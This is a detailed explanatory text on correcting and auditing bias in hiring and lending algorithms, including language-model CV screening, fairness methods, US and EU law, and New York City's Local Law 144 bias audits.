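Developers can correct a biased system through its training data, its training process or its output. They can also train many versions and deploy one with smaller gaps between groups. These corrections can make predictions worse or better. Some require the finished system to use a person's protected characteristic when it makes a decision, which in the United States can itself be disparate treatment.

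### Correcting the data

If the labels are wrong, the most direct correction is to replace them. Changing the health care algorithm's label removed most of its bias without giving the model any data on race. Developers can sometimes change the label without collecting new data. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on American tax records. Their disparate impact fell when researchers changed the target from whether a taxpayer had committed fraud to how much money an audit would recover.

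The remedy for groups missing from the data is fuller sampling, which can be expensive. But extra records or features often make a model more accurate overall, and Black and colleagues argue that a firm should at least make every such investment that pays for itself.

If no better label is available, developers can change how much each record counts. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call this reweighing. A record from group a with label y gets the weight

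w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

P(a) is the group's share of all records, P(y) is the label's share, and P(a, y) is the share of records with both. The numerator is the share of records that would have both if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually do. In the hiring example, each group makes up half of the 2,000 applicants, and 40% of all applicants have the label "qualified".

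| Applicants | Number | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, recorded as qualified | 500 | 0.5 × 0.4/0.25 = 0.8 | 400 |
| A, recorded as unqualified | 500 | 0.5 × 0.6/0.25 = 1.2 | 600 |
| B, recorded as qualified | 300 | 0.5 × 0.4/0.15 = 1.33 | 400 |
| B, recorded as unqualified | 700 | 0.5 × 0.6/0.35 = 0.86 | 600 |

Each group now counts as having 400 qualified applicants. The training algorithm multiplies the penalty for each mistake by the record's weight, so the penalty for misclassifying a qualified applicant from B is 1.67 times the penalty for misclassifying one from A.

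Kamiran and Calders also tried two blunter methods. One changes labels. In this example, it would mark 100 unqualified people from B as qualified and 100 qualified people from A as unqualified, choosing those a preliminary model scores as borderline. The other duplicates some borderline records and drops others. On the Adult census records, this second method cut the gap between the shares of men and women a decision tree predicted to be high earners from 16.5 percentage points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Deleting only the sex column left the gap at 16.7 points. Plain reweighing also reduced the gap and kept accuracy high, but the trade-off between the two was usually somewhat worse.

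All these methods use the protected characteristic to prepare the data, but the finished model can work without it. Kamiran and Calders preferred this because they thought it contradictory to consult someone's sex to make sure a decision does not depend on it.

Reweighing can balance the totals without correcting wrong labels. Suppose that managers wrongly rejected 200 qualified people from B. The weights do not identify them, so all 200 still count as unqualified, and the model learns to select more people who resemble the 300 whom the managers approved. If the only women they approved had unbroken careers, the corrected model may select more such women and continue to reject the others. The balance may also not hold for new applicants, as Amsterdam found with a reweighted model for checking welfare applications.

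### Adding fairness to the training objective

Instead of altering the data, developers can alter what the training algorithm tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises the average of J(f(x), y), the penalty for wrong predictions. A fairness penalty adds a second term:

average of J(f(x), y) + λ × gap

The gap is whichever difference between groups the developer has chosen, such as the difference in selection rates, and λ sets how much it matters. Suppose J is the share of applicants the model gets wrong. One model is wrong about 16% of applicants and has a 20-point gap, and another is wrong about 18% and has a 10-point gap. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.18 and 0.19, so training favours the first model. If λ is 0.3, they are 0.22 and 0.21, so it favours the second. The models tie when λ is 0.2, which means giving up a fifth of a point of accuracy for each point by which the gap shrinks.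 The data don't determine what λ should be. A constraint replaces λ with a limit on the gap, for example by requiring the most accurate model whose gap is at most 5 points, but someone still has to justify that limit.

In addition to any loss of accuracy, a model trained under such a constraint can lose its calibration, as Pleiss and colleagues warn. Recalibrating the model afterwards changes its scores, which can violate the constraint again.

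Developers need to know which group each person belongs to in order to calculate the gap during training, but the finished model usually doesn't need this information. A model that isn't given applicants' sex can treat women more favourably only through features that indicate it, such as membership of a women's chess club. The correction works through the same proxies as the original bias, so it may do little for women whose CVs contain no such clue.

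### Setting a different cutoff for each group

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the cutoff at which a score becomes a decision. This correction is the simplest to describe, but it also has the clearest legal problem.

Within each group, every cutoff produces one true positive rate and one false positive rate. To equalize true positive rates, the developer picks the cutoff in each group that gives the agreed rate. To equalize both rates, the developer needs a pair of rates that is achievable in every group, which may be impossible with a single cutoff per group. In that case, Hardt and colleagues use two cutoffs. People above the higher one are always accepted, people below the lower one are always rejected, and those in between are accepted with a fixed probability. This method cannot improve predictions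 for the group that the model predicts least accurately, so it equalizes the rates by making decisions about everyone else equally poor.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calculates what fairness requirements would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. The lender makes money on a group of borrowers if at least 82% of them keep up their payments. To maximize profit, it has to set a separate cutoff for each race, at the score where 82% of borrowers of that race keep up their payments.

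| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equal error rates | 80.2% |
| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

Among borrowers who would have repaid, Black borrowers were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian borrowers when everyone faced the same cutoff. Equal selection rates reversed the pattern. Hardt and colleagues favour equal true positive rates partly because, when a model predicts badly for a small group, the lender loses money instead of the group losing loans, and the lender can improve the predictions by collecting better data. They advise trying better data and features first, and adjusting cutoffs only when that is no longer an option.

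This argument depends on the labels being accurate. The hiring tool's recorded true positive rate is already 80% in both groups, so this correction would not change the tool, even if its real rate for group B were 51%.

Hardt and colleagues also admit that the method cannot distinguish profiling from legitimate prediction. In one example, a score uses a trait such as the language a family speaks at home, which indicates race but does not itself affect repayment. In the other, the score uses wealth, which does affect repayment and also differs between races. They construct the two cases so that scores, outcomes and groups have identical statistics, so the method makes the same adjustment in both. That adjustment removes profiling in the first case but amounts to a kind of affirmative action in the second.

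Separate cutoffs, unlike corrections to data and training, require data on each person's group when the system makes a decision. Title VII bars American employers from using separate cutoffs based on race or sex.

### Searching among equally accurate models

Accuracy measures how often a model is wrong, but not whom its mistakes affect. The hiring tool is wrong about 320 of the 2,000 applicants, rejecting 160 qualified people and selecting 160 unqualified ones. Another tool could be just as accurate but wrong about different people.

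| | Current tool | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from A | 500, of whom 400 qualified | 440, of whom 370 qualified |
| Selected from B | 300, of whom 240 qualified | 360, of whom 270 qualified |
| Total mistakes | 320 | 320 |
| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| True positive rates, A and B | 80% and 80% | 74% and 90% |

The alternative selects the same number of people for interviews, is just as accurate and passes the four-fifths rule, but it creates a 16-point gap in true positive rates where there was none. Researchers who work on such alternatives usually judge them by selection rates, because American disparate impact law uses them.

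Many different models can be equally accurate at the same task, which researchers call model multiplicity. It arises because developers make dozens of choices with no single right answer, such as which features to include, how to fill in missing values and which records to train on. Chance also causes some of the variation between models. Developers already compare many candidates for accuracy, so Black and colleagues argue that comparing their disparities as well would add little work.

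In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested a very simple search on the Adult records. They trained up to 100 random forests (models that combine many decision trees), using a different random sample of the training data for each forest. They chose the forest with the smallest gap in selection rates on a second set of records, then tested it on a third. On average over 2,000 repetitions, trying more forests reduced the gap on the third set without making the predictions less useful.

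Upstart, the lender behind the proxy test described earlier, went through a similar exercise when it agreed to let an independent monitor examine its lending model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones, then tried different combinations of the model's existing features and different training settings. Upstart's own performance measure had a margin of uncertainty, and the monitor treated any model within that margin as equally good. It found several workable alternatives with smaller approval gaps. Upstart replied that the approach would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy" of its models and declined to adopt it. After almost two years of cooperation, the two sides still disagreed about what "equally good" meant, and Upstart had changed its model in the meantime.

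Black and colleagues take the case as proof that searches work, and it does show that a fairly narrow search can turn up alternatives. But it also shows that a company can defeat the search by defining performance strictly enough, and an outsider has little standing to say that a fraction of a point does not matter to the business.

Searches have technical limits too. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. Coming close is feasible, at least for someone with full information about the population, so this result is a poor reason not to search. A more serious problem is that an alternative may look better only on the data used to find it. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves exactly the people with good outcomes in the developer's old data and everyone in the newer data.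 No lender could use this rule, even though it is perfectly accurate on the old data and shows no gap between groups on the newer data.

Less absurd versions of this are hard to spot. If a developer tries a hundred models, the one with the smallest measured gap probably owes that result partly to chance. A company could exploit this to make its system look fairer, which researchers call D-hacking. A claimant could do something similar by waiting for the results from real applicants and then picking a model that the company had no reason to prefer at the time. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court cannot rely on measured results alone and must ask whether an alternative could reasonably have been expected to do better on new people.

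It is also unsettled who should search for a less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues want the company to do it, since it has the data and the staff. They point out that under the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, an employer validating a test is already expected to make a reasonable search for alternatives. The Office of Legal Counsel would leave the search to the claimant, but a rejected applicant who has never seen the training data could hardly find an alternative and prove that it works equally well.

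### Does fairness always cost accuracy?

Companies often defend a gap between groups as necessary for accurate prediction. They are right when the model is perfect and the requirement is equal selection rates. If the hiring tool matched the record perfectly, it would select 500 people from A and 300 from B. To select 400 from each, it would have to drop 100 qualified people from A and add 100 unqualified people from B, lowering its accuracy from 100% to 90%. Kamiran and Calders prove that no method of equalizing the rates loses less accuracy if the total number selected stays the same.

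Real models are not perfect, and that changes the answer. The hiring tool is 84% accurate, well below the 90% that is possible with equal selection rates. Laufer and colleagues work out where the conflict begins. In the simplest version of their measure, a model's usefulness is its overall true positive rate minus its overall false positive rate. A selection with no gap and at least as much usefulness exists whenever the current model scores no higher than

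1 − min(n_A/n₊, n_B/n₋) × (p_A − p_B)

Here n_A and n_B are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people, and p_A and p_B are the base rates, with p_A > p_B. For this employer the threshold is 1 − min(1,000/800, 1,000/1,200) × 0.2, or about 0.83. The tool scores 640/800 − 160/1,200, or about 0.67.

This refutes the claim that the gap is mathematically unavoidable, but it does not give the employer a better tool. The calculation assumes knowledge of every applicant's true outcome, and Laufer and colleagues say that the models it describes may not be available in practice. The search on the Adult records is better evidence, since it narrowed the gap with no loss of accuracy. Kamiran and Calders' experiment on the same dataset shows a more typical tradeoff, removing most of the gap while losing less than two points of accuracy.

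A correction can also appear to reduce accuracy only because the labels are wrong. In the earlier example where managers overlooked 200 of B's qualified people, a tool that selected exactly the right 1,000 applicants would have a measured accuracy of only 90%. Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process. They still measured accuracy against the original labels, because the alternative was to guess which labels were wrong.

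The law sometimes requires a correction even when it makes predictions less accurate. Men have more car accidents than women, so an insurer that ignores sex predicts claims less well. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge women less on that basis.

### Correcting a language model

Employers that use a general-purpose language model to assess CVs have usually not trained it, so they cannot reweigh its training text. Their easiest option is to change the instruction, by telling the model that discrimination is illegal or that race and sex must not affect its answer. This worked well in earlier experiments with short, simple prompts.

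In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether anti-bias instructions still worked when the task looked more like real hiring. They took about 110 real CVs from IT workers, varied the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, and four smaller open models from Google and Mistral.

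With the simple prompts, the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, while keeping the same CVs and the instruction against bias. With Meta's details, the three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral's model grew from 2 points to 11.

Across the main tests, the gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Deleting the phrases about diversity taken from Meta's careers page left the gaps about the same, which suggests those phrases were not the main cause. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering made the gap disappear, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

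The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs depending on the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned either. An employer who read the explanations would have found only ordinary comments about skills and experience.

Removing names would not have been enough either. When the researchers replaced names with membership of an alumni network, the open models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. An edit designed to remove only demographic information greatly reduced this gap too, which suggests that race accounted for much of it, although a college can also signal other things, such as prestige.

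That edit is the remedy Karvonen and Marks propose. As a language model processes each word, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers ran the open models on a separate set of invented decisions about people and averaged the activations for Black and white people, and for men and women. The difference between two averages gives a direction, u, along which the model's activations vary with race or sex. They then changed every activation v as follows:

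v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The product v·u measures how far the activation lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If texts about white candidates average 3 on this scale and texts about Black candidates average 1, the edit sets every text to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers applied this edit at every word and every layer, once for race and once for sex.

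The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all of them, including for companies and prompts not used to find the directions. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral's model, 0.5 for Gemma 2, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the two versions of Gemma 3. A cruder edit that set the value to zero instead of the midpoint left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers.

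These results are impressive for a correction that requires no retraining. However, Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan halved racial bias in two small models but worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. The new study covers only two races and two sexes, mostly leaves out job descriptions, and does not test age or disability. Only someone with access to a model's internals can edit them, so an employer that rents a commercial model has to rely on the provider to make the correction.

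Fine-tuning lies between the two. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and receive the same rating. Karvonen and Marks think targeted training might eventually solve some of these problems, but they did not test it. Given the earlier findings on post-training, one risk is that training that covers race thoroughly but disability thinly can leave disabled candidates at a disadvantage. A fine-tuned model also needs testing with the employer's actual prompt, because an instruction that passed a simple test failed in a realistic one.

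### When is the correction itself discrimination?

| Correction | Do developers use people's groups? | Does the system need the person's group to decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Better labels | Only to check the result | No |
| Fuller sampling | Yes, to see who is missing | No |
| Reweighing, relabelling or duplicating records | Yes | No |
| Fairness penalty or constraint | Yes | Usually not |
| Group-specific cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
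| Search among models | Yes, to compare them | No |
| Instruction to a language model | Only to check the result | No |
| Fine-tuning on paired CVs | Yes, to build the pairs | No |
| Edit to internal representations | Yes, to find the direction | No, everyone gets the same edit |

Group-specific cutoffs are easier to settle legally. American lawyers disagree about corrections that use race only during development, and much of the argument concerns *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case brought by New Haven firefighters.

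The Office of Legal Counsel reads the case broadly, to mean that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, because some people lose out as a result. On this reasoning, an employer that picks one model over another because it selects more Black applicants would discriminate against the white applicants whom the other model would have chosen. Reweighing by race would be open to the same objection. To support its reading, the office cites the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on voting districts and Justice Alito's dissent from the court's refusal to hear a school admissions case. Neither is a ruling about employers choosing between tests.

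Black and colleagues answer that the legal problem lies in classifying individuals by race. The university admissions policies that the Supreme Court struck down in 2023 counted race in favour of particular applicants. A developer who compares two models' overall results does not decide any applicant's case on the basis of race, and courts have long allowed organisations to pursue equality by neutral means. But Black and colleagues accept that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns.

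*Ricci* itself supports a distinction based on timing. New Haven discarded the exam results after firefighters had studied for the exam and taken it, so identifiable people lost promotions they had earned. The majority also said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Choosing between models before anyone has applied looks much more like designing a test than discarding its results, while replacing a model and rescoring people who have already passed looks more like what New Haven did.

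An employer in that second position needs the strong basis in evidence that New Haven lacked. An impact ratio of 0.6 would not be enough, since the employer could still win by justifying the tool. The employer would also need evidence that the scores have little to do with the job, or that an equally good alternative with a smaller gap exists. A careful search among models can produce evidence of such an alternative.

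The office's position is difficult to apply here because the office also treats refusing such an alternative as a sign of discrimination. An employer that knows of an alternative is therefore at risk whether it adopts or refuses it. Black and colleagues' reading avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer it, but no court has yet decided the question for a machine-learning model.

EU law raises a similar problem for cutoffs that depend on a person's ethnicity. Article 4a lets organisations process ethnicity data to correct bias, but that permission is not a defence to a claim of direct discrimination.

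Improving the labels carries the least legal risk under any of these views. An employer that switches from predicting who gets hired to predicting how well people do the job can defend the change without mentioning race or sex.

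## How do testers check a system that scores or selects people?

Even after correcting a system, developers need to check how it treats real applicants. The usual method is an outcome test, which compares how often the system's decisions favour each group. The tester chooses which decision, groups and period to examine, identifies each person's group, and calculates the rates. The tester then estimates how much of the gap could be due to chance and looks for causes. The arithmetic is easy, but the tester's choices can determine whether the system passes.

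### What to count

Hiring usually happens in stages, and a test of the final result can miss a problem at one of them. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), candidates for promotion to supervisor first had to pass a written exam, which 80% of white candidates and 54% of Black candidates passed. The state ultimately promoted 23% of its Black candidates and 14% of its white candidates. The Supreme Court held that those who failed the exam could sue over it despite the favourable final result. For the same reason, a tester checking a CV screener should check whom the screener rejected, even if the people the employer hired look balanced.

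The tester also has to decide who counts as an applicant. People who gave up halfway through a timed online assessment may not appear in the tool's records, and leaving them out could hide a problem for disabled applicants. Someone who applied for 40 jobs may appear 40 times, and a tester who counts those entries as 40 people will be too confident in the result.

A longer test period covers more people, but it should not include a change to the model. If the provider installed a new version in June, the average for the year describes neither version accurately. A tester who picks the period after seeing the results could also choose one in which the gap happened to be small, which is a form of the D-hacking described earlier.

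American hiring audits usually report selection rates, which the four-fifths rule compares. Unlike true positive rates and precision, selection rates do not depend on a record of who was qualified, which may be biased.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

Job applicants can usually decline to state their race or sex, and those who decline may differ from those who answer. For example, an applicant who expects discrimination has a reason to leave the question blank. US law generally forbids lenders from asking about race, with exceptions such as mortgages.

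Testers who lack the data often estimate race from names and addresses. The best-known American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses Census Bureau tables on the racial make-up of common surnames and small areas. It combines them as follows:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The tester calculates the right-hand side for every group and scales the results so that they add to 1. Suppose 60% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and the other 40% are white. Suppose also that 2 in every 10,000 Black Americans live in the applicant's area, compared with 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The products are in the ratio 0.6 × 2 to 0.4 × 1, or 1.2 to 0.4, so the applicant has a 75% probability of being Black.

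The method assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. It often distinguishes poorly between Black and white Americans, because many of them share surnames, and it can misclassify people who took a spouse's name.

Random mistakes of this kind make a gap look smaller. The hiring tool from the first section selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.60. If each group has 1,000 people and the method mislabels a random 30% of each, the people labelled A are 700 from A and 300 from B, and the tool selects 350 + 90 = 440 of them. It selects 210 + 150 = 360 of the 1,000 people labelled B. The measured ratio is 0.82, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule.

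Non-random mistakes can exaggerate the gap instead. Suppose the method mistakes 200 people from B for members of A because they live in wealthy areas where most residents belong to A, and the tool selects half of these 200. The tool has then selected 600 of the 1,200 people labelled A (50%) and 200 of the 800 labelled B (25%), so the measured ratio falls to 0.50. A tester can estimate such errors by trying the method on applicants who stated their race, although they may not be typical of those who didn't.

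Inferring ethnicity probably does not avoid the EU's privacy rules either. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which reveal a sensitive trait indirectly get the same protection as data that state it, so a tester would still need a permission such as the one in Article 4a.

### Is the gap large, and could it be chance?

The four-fifths rule measures how large a gap is. A significance test measures how easily chance could have produced it. For two selection rates, the usual test calculates

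z = (p_A − p_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here p_A and p_B are the groups' selection rates, n_A and n_B are their numbers of applicants, and p is the combined selection rate. If a tool had no tendency to favour either group, z would be above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time. In a 1977 case about jury selection, the US Supreme Court suggested that chance is a doubtful explanation for a difference of more than two or three standard deviations, which corresponds to a z above 2 or 3.

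The two measures can disagree, as the first two rows of this table show.

| Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | z | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.32 to 1.77 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,750 of 10,000 | 0.95 | 3.5 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| 500 of 1,000 (the hiring tool) | 300 of 1,000 | 0.60 | 9.1 | 0.54 to 0.67 |

Suppose a system selects 8 of 20 applicants from group A and 6 of 20 from group B. The ratio of selection rates is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule, but chance alone would produce a gap that large more than half the time. Selecting one more person from B would raise the ratio to 0.875, which passes. In a test with 10,000 applicants in each group, a gap can be so small that applicants from B have nearly the same prospects as those from A, even though chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 2,500 tests.

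Under the Uniform Guidelines, which American employers may soon lose, a gap too small to breach the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

A requirement that used only one of the measures would be easy to evade or unfair to apply. An employer that selected 8 of 20 people from A and 3 of 20 from B would have an impact ratio of 0.375 but a z below 2. A company could keep all its tests that small by reporting each job and month separately. But a very large employer could fail a significance test over a gap that hardly affects anyone.

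The interval in the last column is more useful than either measure alone, because it gives the range of underlying ratios that fit the data reasonably well. The data in the first row are consistent with anything from severe bias against B to a strong preference for B, so we can't yet tell whether the system favors either group.

The four-fifths rule also depends on which outcome the tester counts. If a tool lets through 98% of group A and 90% of group B, the ratio is 0.92 and the tool passes. But it rejects 10% of B and 2% of A, so an applicant from B is five times as likely to be rejected. A tool that rejects few people will nearly always pass, however unevenly it chooses them.

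### Small and overlapping groups

Testers also look at combinations of groups, because equal rates by race and by sex can hide the fairness gerrymandering described earlier. New York's audits use seven racial and ethnic categories and two sexes, which make 14 combined groups, and some will be tiny.

Small groups cause false alarms. Suppose a tool picks people by lottery, with a 30% chance for everyone, and each of the 14 groups has 50 applicants. The luckiest group's selection rate will typically be around 41% and the unluckiest group's around 19%, which gives an impact ratio below 0.5 even though a lottery cannot discriminate. Because the impact ratio compares each group's rate with the highest rate, the worst ratio tends to fall as the tester adds groups. Significance tests have a similar problem, since one in 20 will look significant by chance at the usual threshold.

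Testers can also miss real problems in small groups, for the same reason that the 20-person test could not detect a ratio of 0.375. Merging small groups gives steadier figures but may combine people whom the tool treats very differently. It's usually better to collect data for longer and report the result as unknown until there is enough. Leaving a small group out of the report gives readers no warning of a possible problem.

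### Looking for the cause

Even a large and statistically certain gap between groups does not show what caused it. The gap in the hiring tool's results could have arisen because the groups applied in different proportions to two jobs with different numbers of openings.

| Job | Selected from A | Selected from B | Selection rate for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 450 of 750 | 150 of 250 | 60% |
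| Engineering | 50 of 250 | 150 of 750 | 20% |
| Total | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 50% and 30% |

The tool selects the same share of both groups for each job. The overall gap arises only because most people from B applied for the job that was harder to get. There may be nothing unfair about that, but if the employer's website had recommended engineering jobs to B and sales jobs to A, the tester would need to examine the website next.

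A tester with access to the tool can also change one feature and run it again on the same applicants. If the difference between men and women halves when the tool ignores gaps in employment, for example, the employer knows which feature it has to justify. The employer should then check whether people with such gaps do the job worse.

### Invented applicants

A system that has not gone live has made no decisions to count, so testers sometimes use synthetic data, which describe invented people. Synthetic data work well for specific questions, such as whether the tool scores a CV lower after a tester adds membership of a women's chess club. They are a poor way to estimate an impact ratio, because the ratio depends on who really applies. If the invented men and women have identical careers, the test will not reveal that the tool penalises career breaks, and if the tester gives the women more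 breaks, the result depends on how many more.

### What an outsider can establish

Researchers, journalists and rejected applicants usually cannot get an employer's records. ProPublica could test COMPAS only because it obtained the scores from the county sheriff through a public records request, which private employers do not have to answer.

An outsider can send an employer matched applications and count the replies. She would need about 1,100 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between reply rates of 25% and 20%. But she could not tell whether the software or a recruiter caused the difference, and she would not learn the impact ratio among real applicants. If the provider lets her use the tool directly, she can run thousands of cases and rule out the recruiter as the cause. Volunteers can pool their own results, but people who feel badly treated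 are more likely to take part.

Outsiders can therefore sometimes show that a system treats particular applications differently, but rarely that it is fair overall. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, favour giving auditors more access. For example, they describe a connection that would let an auditor run any test without seeing the provider's proprietary code and parameters.

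### New York City's audit law

New York City tried to give outsiders access to test results by making employers publish them. Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

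The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, published two drafts of its rule in 2022 and held a hearing on each, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). It issued the final rule in April 2023 and began enforcement on 5 July.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor must report the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. The auditor may leave out groups that make up under 2% of the data, but must state how many people are missing from the calculations because their sex or race is unknown. The law does not cover age or disability, so an audit could not have helped the older applicants suing Workday.

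New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* also requires the employer to tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so an employer could publish the hiring tool's impact ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool without breaking that law. Other discrimination laws would still apply, but the city's Commission on Human Rights enforces those, not DCWP.

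Whether the law covers a tool depends on how the employer uses it. According to *Null Compliance*, an employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of its staff. Two employers could therefore buy the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets any of these conditions.

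*Null Compliance* reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a visible audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, may have posted the report somewhere hard to find, or may have done an audit and chosen not to publish it.

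An employer might have good reason to keep an audit private. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year if the city counts one violation a day. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination claim, and no federal rule protects employers that publish. Published audits are therefore probably more favourable than unpublished ones.

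Connecticut's law on similar tools creates a different incentive. From October 2027, employers there must notify people about the tools but need not audit them (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). If someone sues, however, courts may consider the employer's efforts to test for bias.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under Local Law 144 between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, since one report may cover several tools or jobs. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry survey found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. The law does not cover all such software, so we cannot tell from these figures how many companies should have published one.

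In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with an earlier analysis of 13 reports, in which 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8, because one audit can contain many ratios. An audit that covers both sexes, seven racial groups and all 14 combinations contains 23. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of such audits would contain at least one below 0.8.

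All the low ratios came from comparing groups by race or by race and sex together, never by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The others showed no clear pattern. Some of the low ratios may be false alarms caused by small groups, which the four-fifths rule cannot distinguish from real differences.

The missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several there were far more people with missing data than with known data. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated how far the missing people could change each ratio. If a tool selected s of the n people known to belong to a group, and x people have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

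s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

To calculate the lower limit of a group's selection rate, testers assume that all the missing people belong to the group and that the tool rejected them all. For the upper limit, they assume instead that the tool selected them all. They then divide each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group to get the limits of the impact ratio.

Suppose an audit reports that a tool selected 500 of 1,000 people from group A and 90 of 200 from group B, and that another 100 people did not state their group. The reported ratio of B's selection rate to A's is 45%/50% = 0.90. If all 100 belong to B, B's rate is between 90/300 = 30% and 190/300 = 63%, depending on how many of them were selected, so the ratio is between 0.60 and 1.27.

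Across the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in this worst case. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. Under that assumption, about 17 of the 100 missing people in the example would belong to B, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.83.

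The calculation shows that many of the reassuring ratios could be wrong, but neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools actually fail. The milder assumption still allows that the tool rejected every missing member of the group, but it could also be too generous, because people who decline to answer may differ from those who do.

Auditors could narrow the range of possible ratios without asking anyone's race, because the tool's records show whether it selected each person whose race is missing. If it selected 48 of the 100 such people in the example, at most 52 of them could be rejected members of B. With A's rate held at 50%, the lowest possible ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.71. Local Law 144 does not require auditors to report how many people with missing race data were selected.

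### How an audit can mislead

Some audits did not measure the tool's real effects because their data were artificial. Local Law 144 allows "test data" when an employer has too few real records for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports used such data. Gerchick and colleagues found that one audit took its applicants' scores from a standard random-number function. With enough invented applicants, random scores produce impact ratios close to 1 for any tool, because the tool did not produce the scores. In another audit's test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

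Real data can be misleading too, since the law lets an auditor combine records from many employers that use the same tool. Suppose ten employers pool their results. At nine of them, the tool selects 1,800 of 3,600 people from group A and 450 of 900 from group B, or 50% of each. At the tenth, which uses a different cutoff, it selects 200 of 400 from group A but only 30 of 100 from group B. The tenth employer's impact ratio is 30%/50% = 0.60, but the pooled ratio is 48%/50% = 0.96, and all ten employers can publish the pooled ratio.

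Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each published reports on tools from the video-interview company HireVue, and these reports appeared to contain results from the same analyses. Pooling data across employers may explain this and is legal, but an applicant to JetBlue would still learn little about JetBlue's own results.

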